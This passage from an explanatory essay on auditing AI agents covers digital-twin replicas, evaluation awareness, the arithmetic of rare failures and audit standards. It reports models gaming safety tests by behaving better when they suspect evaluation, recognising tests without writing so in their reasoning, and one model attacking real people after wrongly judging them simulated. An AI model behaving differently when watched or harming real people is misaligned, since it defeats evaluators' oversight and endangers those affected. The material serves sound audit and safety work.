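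In the first of three measurements, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of live traffic and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated deployment conversations. Traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the live conversations the copy flagged came from users informally testing the model or seeking help with school assignments.

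This first measure shows what a model can detect when asked. The other two cover what it wrote in its reasoning while it worked. The model stated that it was in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of live traffic. It reasoned about oversight more generally, which OpenAI's researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of those samples and 0.12% of live traffic. On all three measures, simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of live traffic.

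GPT-5.2 is now an old model, and newer ones seem more aware of being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than anticipated. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

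*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the evaluation awareness of Chinese models rose from near zero to close to the American level within a few months. A bank that chooses an open-weight Chinese model, as Nubank did, therefore cannot assume that its model is too simple to notice that it is being tested.

Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model has recognised. *凤凰网* reports AISI's estimate that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Such a model could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in certain scenarios, most of the open-weight models it covers almost never mentioned a test, and it looks for unexpressed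 awareness in the models' internal activity.

In Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated audit of the model, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed. Without that information, an auditor cannot tell whether the model would behave better or worse with real customers.

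### Does awareness make a model look better or worse?

In several studies, models behaved better when they were aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on a single task.

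The possible effect on an audit is easy to calculate. Suppose the model recognises a share q of the replica's conversations as tests, and fails at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it does not. The replica will then show:

observed rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Using peralice's rates of 7% when the model recognises a test and 34% when it doesn't, an auditor would observe a rate of 12.4% in a replica that the model recognises 80% of the time. The rate in production would be 34% if the model never mistook real customers for a test.

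Models can also behave worse in evaluations than in production. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in production. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the true purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

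These findings are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on its guess about what the testers want. A model that thinks the bank is testing honesty may refuse every doubtful refund, while one that thinks the bank is testing customer satisfaction may grant them all. An auditor therefore can't correct a replica's results by a fixed amount to account for the model's awareness of being tested, because even the direction of the error may differ between models and between tests.

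A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulated copies (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

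Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. The bank's auditor should therefore record a failure if the agent pays an improper £90 in the replica, even if it remarks in its reasoning that the customer is probably fake, because it might make the same remark about a real customer.

### Twins that look artificial

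Many small details could reveal that the bank's agent is running in a replica. The simulated customers might write far too much, as Alcobaça and colleagues found at Nubank. The accounts might have round balances and only three payments each, and the refund tool might reply in a few milliseconds with a reference number that ends in "0001".

Polishing these details may not be the best use of engineers' time. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that a model's awareness of being tested depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks. If that holds for support agents, a believable dispute over £42 matters more than a convincing account number, and a customer who asks the agent to reveal its system prompt will make it suspicious however real the account looks. Engineers can also build tests from real incidents. OpenAI did this with an agent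 that worked on long tasks, and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

An auditor can check how artificial a replica looks before trusting its results. One way is to mix replica conversations with live ones and ask a language model to sort them, as Williams and colleagues did. If it labels 5% of live conversations and 90% of replica ones as simulated, the model under test can probably tell them apart too. The auditor can also run the same tests unchanged, then with a sentence saying they are tests, and then with a sentence stating their purpose. If the agent's refund decisions change a lot, its behaviour in the replica depends on what it believes about the situation, and the auditor has little reason to rely on the failure rate. If the decisions don't change, the result is more trustworthy, though the agent may have recognised the test without being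 told.

A model may believe that a replica is real and still behave differently in production. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes this case, which arises when the evaluation does not accurately model the deployment. For example, the bank's agent might fully believe in a replica where the payments search never times out. The auditor would learn how the agent behaves when the search works, but not what it tells customers when the search times out and returns no results. Such errors can be large, as they were for calculator hacking, even though simulated deployment looked almost exactly like live traffic by all three measures of awareness.

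### The arithmetic of rare failures

An accurate, convincing replica still cannot reveal failures that are too rare to occur in it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, and a million support a claim that it is below 3 in a million.

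If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, an auditor who simulates a million conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). The auditor would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages.

Suppose the bank's auditor wants to be 95% confident that the agent will make fewer than one improper refund a year on average. The bank has 1.2 million chats a year, so random sampling would require 3.6 million simulated chats without a failure. But only 24,000 chats a year lead to a refund. If the auditor can identify the kinds of conversation that lead to refunds and simulates only those, 72,000 chats without a failure are enough. Williams and colleagues suggest a general version of this approach for future work, in which the auditor samples dangerous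 situations more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

If the judge catches only 60% of improper refunds, the auditor needs 120,000 clean runs instead of 72,000. If the replica understates the real rate by a factor of k, the upper limit on the production rate is 3k/n instead of 3/n. With an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, 72,000 clean runs would be consistent with up to 21 improper refunds a year. The tests must also be independent. An auditor who runs 500 customer scripts 144 times each gets 72,000 conversations but learns about only 500 customers.

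The calculation is harder for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, because no grader exists for them. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 replies or more, and they found none. A failure at exactly that rate should appear about 20 times in their 700,000 conversations. The conclusion depends on their assumption that the audit notices any new type that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was unusually common.

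However much computing power testers have, simulating ordinary conversations gives them almost no evidence about whether a deliberate attack would work, because fraudsters do not choose their messages at random. A trick that no ordinary customer would stumble on in ten million chats may work every time for somebody who knows it, so testers have to search for such tricks directly.

### Scoring forecasts after release

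The dispute over replicas would be easier to settle if companies published forecasts before each release and scored them afterwards. OpenAI has come closest, but its best forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made after the release, and its own staff chose the categories, ran the graders and did the scoring.

The bank could test the replica before a new model arrives by replaying the current model on recent prefixes from its logs and comparing the failure rate with the rate in production. Any difference beyond chance would come from the replica or its tools, and engineers could fix it before using the replica to make forecasts.

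Before the next change of model, the bank would run the new model in a replay and give the auditor a forecast for each kind of failure, together with the grading instructions. After a month of live use, the auditor would apply those instructions to a sample of real conversations and use the results to score both the forecast and the assumption that nothing has changed. If the replica's forecasts are no more accurate than that assumption over several releases, last year's logs are just as good a guide and cost much less.

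The accuracy a forecast needs depends on the requirement. If the bank may give at most 50 improper refunds per 100,000 chats and the replica predicts 20, the true rate could be up to 2.5 times the forecast and the bank would still comply. OpenAI's median error would fall within that margin, but its largest error would not. If 20 forecasts in a row stayed within the margin, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar forecasts would fall outside it. The 20 forecasts would have to come from different releases, since forecasts for the same release share the replica's faults. A bank that changes its model four times a year would need five years to collect them.

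## What does an audit have to establish?

The bank would need those five years of forecasts only if its audit had to establish how often the agent fails. Many audits have to establish something else, such as whether the bank encrypts its connections or has put somebody in charge of AI risks. People holding the three positions therefore disagree partly because they have different audits in mind. A security auditor who accepts an inventory and a regulator who wants to read live conversations may both be right about their own work.

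A requirement may concern the measures an organisation has taken, how well those measures worked over a period, or how the AI system performs. Most laws and standards mix these, so an auditor has to classify each requirement separately.

### Security measures and management systems

Article 21 of NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, requires organisations in important sectors to take "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures". Its list of measures is typical of security rules. EU banks follow a separate law on these points, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, but NIS2 covers many of their suppliers, including cloud providers.

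An inventory replica can supply much of the evidence for the list's items on cryptography, vulnerability handling, access control and asset management. It is less useful for backups, because a record of last night's backup does not show that anyone can restore it. The list also includes procedures "to assess the effectiveness of cybersecurity risk-management measures". An auditor can confirm that these procedures exist by reading them, but staff have to test the measures to follow them.

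Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation assesses its security risks, chooses controls to reduce them, and records which controls from the standard's reference list apply. A certificate means that the organisation runs this process properly, not that every server is secure.

ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI, with requirements for "establishing, implementing, maintaining, and continually improving" a management system. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) states that an assessment against this standard "does not validate the technical security or safety properties" of the AI the organisation manages. The bank could conform even if its agent made a forbidden promise in 4% of chats, as long as staff had measured the problem, judged the risk and started to correct it.

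Surve and colleagues split the standard's main clauses into 159 questions. For each one, they record whether an organisation conforms and score how well it documents, applies, monitors, improves and coordinates the practice. They tried this on an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Of the audit entries, 89.9% conformed, but only 34.3% of those reached the researchers' category of high assurance. Under other definitions of high assurance, that share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. The results illustrate how much a pass can leave unresolved before anyone has run the AI, but they don't show how common weak but conforming practices are, because the company is invented.

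### Controls over a period

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over other matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

A copy of one day's settings may be enough for much of a Type 1 report. For a Type 2 report the auditor needs history, and a well-kept inventory can be better than ordinary sampling. Suppose again that the bank's approval step was switched off for six days in March. An auditor who checks 25 randomly chosen days of the year has only a 35% chance of picking at least one of the six. A twin that stored the setting every night would show all six, but it would miss a failure that lasted a few hours between two readings, or one in which the setting stayed on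 but the step stopped working. The auditor needs the refund logs to find those failures.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. A bank that wants an audit opinion covering a whole year has to keep them longer.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) combine such reports with evidence about a model. Under the guidelines, auditors should obtain existing assurance documents, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and confirm that these cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. They should also get a complete inventory of models and compare it with training logs to find any that are missing. They should verify that the company signs its model weights. The guidelines also call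 for adversarial testing, bias detection and robustness evaluations, which "cannot be captured by standard security testing". If a company fixes a fault in a model, auditors should verify that it has retested the model.

### The AI system's own performance

The AI Act goes further than the security standards because some of its duties concern results. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Neither a list of components nor one good test before release can establish this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets the article as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. The auditor therefore needs results from both ordinary and difficult conditions.

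The article gives no figure for an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks. An auditor can test whether a system is as accurate as its provider declares, but needs another standard to judge whether that is accurate enough.

The Act's documentation duties cover test results as well as an inventory of the system. The list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* includes software versions and hardware, but also "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons" and the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. A twin can store these results after somebody has run the model to obtain them. A checklist in *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed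 and recorded robustness test reports. A search of the twin could return "yes" for this item even if the tests were poor.

How far an assessor must go beyond documents depends partly on who does the assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) distinguishes an internal route, where providers assess their own systems, from a third-party route. Credit-scoring systems take the internal route. On the third-party route, a notified body, an organisation approved by a government for this work, starts with the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it can demand further evidence or tests from the provider, and must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can access the trained model and its parameters only "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted".

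This order gives some support to the inventory position, since the law starts with records and allows access to the weights only as a last resort. But the order seems intended more to protect trade secrets than to express confidence in records, and a notified body can run tests long before it sees any weights.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's amending regulation sets a date of 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". An auditor can use an old inventory to see that a bank has replaced the model in its credit-scoring system, but will need tests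 or a legal judgement to decide whether the change is significant.

The support agent is probably not high-risk, but if it serves customers in the EU, its provider has to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay does not cover this duty. An auditor can check the page's code if the bank's website shows a fixed notice above the chat, but if the bank relies on the model to tell customers, somebody has to test whether it does.

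### The American accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The deadlines came later, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

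So the companies will hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due. Until those standards exist, an auditor can examine a company's plans but has little to test its controls against. An opinion on how the controls worked over six months could not come before the summer of 2027, and the schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Since the standards are internal, two companies could also pass by meeting quite different requirements.

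Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments, and another auditor calls for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly to protect careful firms from being undercut. Both have an interest in the answer, but the definitions are indeed missing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among AI security priorities. Some of the paper's authors also sell audits, which they disclose.

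Whether a twin could be used in these audits depends on the standards the companies write in January. If a standard requires a company to encrypt its weights, an inventory could provide most of the evidence. But if it requires a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, an auditor would have to see results from the model.

### Eight controls on the bank's agent

The same sorting works within a single audit. Suppose the bank's auditor has eight controls to assess. Two of them concern the refund credential, the digital key that the agent's software uses to identify itself to the payments system. The credential allows refunds of up to £100 per customer per month, and anything above that needs an employee's approval.

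| Control | Inventory replica | Running replica | Production evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent uses the approved weights | A match, if the server hashed the weights as it loaded them; for a rented model, only the supplier's statement | Nothing about the live weights, but it can supply reference answers for comparison | A match, if the supplier attests each answer; otherwise only signs of a change |
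| 2. Encryption settings are current | Whether the recorded settings meet the policy | Nothing about the live connection | Which settings the live server accepts |
| 3. No component has a known critical vulnerability | Whether a published flaw affects a listed component | Whether an attacker could exploit that flaw in this setup | Whether anyone tried, and how quickly staff installed the fix |
| 4. The refund credential has a £100 cap | The value of the cap and the period it covers | Whether the payments software refuses £150, if the replica contains a real copy of that software | Whether any refund in the period broke the cap |
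| 5. An employee approves refunds above the cap | Whether the step is on, and who may approve | Whether the case reaches the queue and the payment waits | Whether employees checked the cases properly |
| 6. A filter blocks other customers' account numbers | The filter's version and whether it is on | How many planted numbers it blocks | Which numbers reached customers |
| 7. The agent makes no promises against policy | The instruction in the prompt, and any earlier test results | Examples of forbidden promises, and their rate with simulated customers | Their rate with real customers in the period |
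| 8. Error rates are equal across customers' languages | Earlier results for the same version | Differences between translations of the same cases | Differences between real customers, if there are enough of them |

An inventory works best for the second and third controls. The third is manageable because the word "known" limits the claim to flaws listed in a particular database on a particular date. The auditor can safely confirm the encryption settings by opening a few ordinary connections to the live server. A running replica adds little for either control, and building one for this purpose would waste money.

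The approval step depends on people as well as software. An inventory may list the right employees and a replica may put the case in front of them, but they might approve everything without reading it. A copy of the computer system can't measure how often employees catch improper requests, but the auditor could, with management's consent, add 30 improper requests to the live queue and have the payments system hold any that employees approve. If employees reject 27, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%.

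The filter is harder to classify. British account numbers have eight digits, so a simple filter might search each reply for eight digits in a row. It would stop "12345678" but let through "1234 5678" or the same number written in words. An auditor can find out which formats the filter blocks by feeding it invented text, without running any model. But whether account numbers reach customers also depends on the formats the model uses. The bank has a full list of its own account numbers, so a program can convert every logged reply to plain digits and search it for those numbers.

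For the seventh control, an inventory shows only that the bank has told the model what to do. A customer might ask when a £42 refund will arrive, and the agent might promise Friday although the bank guarantees no date. One replica transcript of this would show that the instruction can fail, but the auditor would need a sample of real chats to estimate how often it failed that year.

For the eighth control, a replica has a clear advantage over live evidence. Polish-speaking customers may have different problems from English-speaking ones, so a difference in live error rates might not come from the language. In a replica, the auditor can submit the same cases in both languages. Live samples may also be too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 6%, the auditor needs about 1,860 cases in each language. If the bank receives 30,000 refund requests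 a year and 2% are in Polish, collecting enough Polish cases would take about three years. The requirement also needs a tolerance, such as two percentage points, because no sample can prove that two rates are exactly equal.

### Limits in code and limits in conduct

The eight controls suggest that an auditor must run the real model to test a limit that consists of the model's own conduct, but can use any stand-in for the model to test a limit that ordinary code enforces.

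Let y be the model's output and G(y) what the bank's software does with it. The refund cap is a requirement on G:

for every y, G(y) pays at most £100 a month without approval

A test of the cap does not depend on which model wrote y, or whether a model wrote it at all, so the auditor can replace the model with a short script that requests £150, then £100.01, then £90 three times. The script is a better tester because the model might decline to request £150 and leave the cap untested. But a ban on certain promises is a requirement on y itself, so a test that replaces the model with a script or a cheaper model no longer concerns the agent that customers use.

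The rule holds only if the code controls every route to the money. If the agent also has a tool for goodwill credits, it could pay £150 without using the refund credential, so the auditor needs a complete list of the agent's tools before relying on the test. The code must also decide without relying on the model's judgment. If it skips the approval step whenever the model labels a case "confirmed bank error", the limit depends on that label, and a stand-in cannot show how often the model would apply it wrongly. Similarly, if a filter is itself a trained model, the auditor may test it with a stand-in for the support agent but not with a stand-in for the filter.

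*SEAL-DT* (Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security twins, similarly separates the action a system requests from the action a guard allows. In one of its five simulated scenarios, a hospital's patient monitor starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. The security software raises an alert and requests permission to disconnect the monitor. The guard blocks the request because the patient has no backup monitor. When the researchers add a backup, the guard allows the disconnection. When they instead remove the guard and approve every request, the software disconnects the patient's only monitor.

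A second scenario shows that a guard can work even when most attacks go undetected. Attackers send forged requests to a traffic controller, and across 100 runs with varied conditions the twin detected an average of only 28% of the attacks, but none affected the controller. A separate test with a flood of 50 forged messages gives weaker evidence, because 47 were lost in an overflowing queue and the guard had little to stop. Varlamis and colleagues warn that an absence of harm is evidence only if the records also show attempts that the guard rejected. The bank's auditor should likewise ask for a log of refused refunds, because a year without a payment above the cap is poor evidence if nobody requested one.

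Engineers can use the rule to make an agent easier to audit. If the bank's software inserts every refund date from the payments system and blocks any reply in which the model writes its own date, a promise about dates depends mostly on code. This works for dates and amounts, which software can recognise, but not for a general duty not to mislead customers. A strict block may also stop some correct answers.

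### Stating what a twin can observe

An auditor can apply these distinctions only if the twin's builders state what it covers. Varlamis and colleagues define a secure twin by ten items that its builders must declare. For the bank's inventory replica, the declaration might look like this:

| Item | Declaration for the bank's inventory replica |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The twin's name and version |
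| Referent (what it represents) | The software, settings and permissions around the agent |
| Accepted state | The latest readings that passed the twin's checks |
| Permitted observations | Files, certificates and settings, but no customer chats |
| Update rule | A new reading replaces the old one if its signature is valid |
| Fidelity | Exact for settings; may miss libraries that somebody copied in by hand |
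| Freshness | At most 24 hours old |
| Provenance and uncertainty | The model's name comes from the supplier, and nobody has verified it |
| Policy constraints | Auditors may search the twin but not change it |
| Decision authority | Supports findings about settings, but none about the agent's replies |

The last row would prevent the most likely misuse, and the row on provenance would stop people from presenting a supplier's statement as verified fact when they copy it from one report to the next.

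The framework also separates what happened, what the sensors observed, what the twin accepted as true, what the system decided and what the evidence supports. A claim may use information about what happened only if it came from an observation. To test this rule, Varlamis and colleagues built versions of their twins that could read the simulator's hidden facts. When every observation was lost, one version still reported six attacks and a perfect detection rate. A bank's twin would make a similar mistake if it showed the approval step as active because a policy document requires it, even though no collector had read the setting.

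Each claim also gets a label for the maturity of its evidence, from "planned" and "formalized" through "executable" and "internally validated" to "externally calibrated" and "deployed". Varlamis and colleagues label their own five scenarios "internally validated". All the data were synthetic, the detectors followed simple weighted rules instead of learned ones, and nobody outside the project has checked the results. The software passed 114 tests, which is good evidence that a program can enforce declarations of this kind. The study did not test whether auditors who read the declarations reach better conclusions. A twin of an AI agent would also need a declaration the framework lacks, stating which model versions, prompts and kinds of customer its behavioural tests included.

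### Clean reports and scoped opinions

Suppose the bank's auditor uses only the inventory and finds no problems. The report states that the settings meet the policy, no component has a known critical flaw and the system prompt forbids unauthorised promises. The board summary shortens this to "AI agent: compliant", and a director concludes that the agent treats customers properly. Desai describes the same danger in the American audits, where "customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system".

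Supporters of the inventory position can reply that every audit has a scope. An auditor who approves a company's accounts does not certify that its shares are a good investment. A SOC 2 report names the system, the criteria and the date or period, and it may explicitly exclude a supplier's controls. People still find such reports useful despite what they leave out. By this argument, an inventory audit of an AI system is legitimate if it states its limits, and a reader who ignores those limits is at fault.

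The reply is convincing for the first four controls, as long as the report treats a rented model's identity as the supplier's statement. It does not help with the seventh. An auditor who passes that control because the prompt contains the right sentence has given an unsupported opinion about the agent's promises rather than a narrow one. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence on a point qualify their opinion or decline to give one. The bank's auditor could likewise conclude that the instruction exists and decline to conclude whether the agent follows it.

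Exclusions in separate audits can also leave the agent that customers talk to untested, even when both opinions are accurate and properly scoped. The bank's auditor may exclude the AI company's model, while the AI company's auditor covers its servers and staff but has never seen the bank's prompt or refund tool. Desai points to one attempt to close this gap, a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly tests of the agent. A bank that buys the two assessments separately could get much of the same benefit by asking both auditors to list all eight controls, including those they did not test, and comparing the lists.
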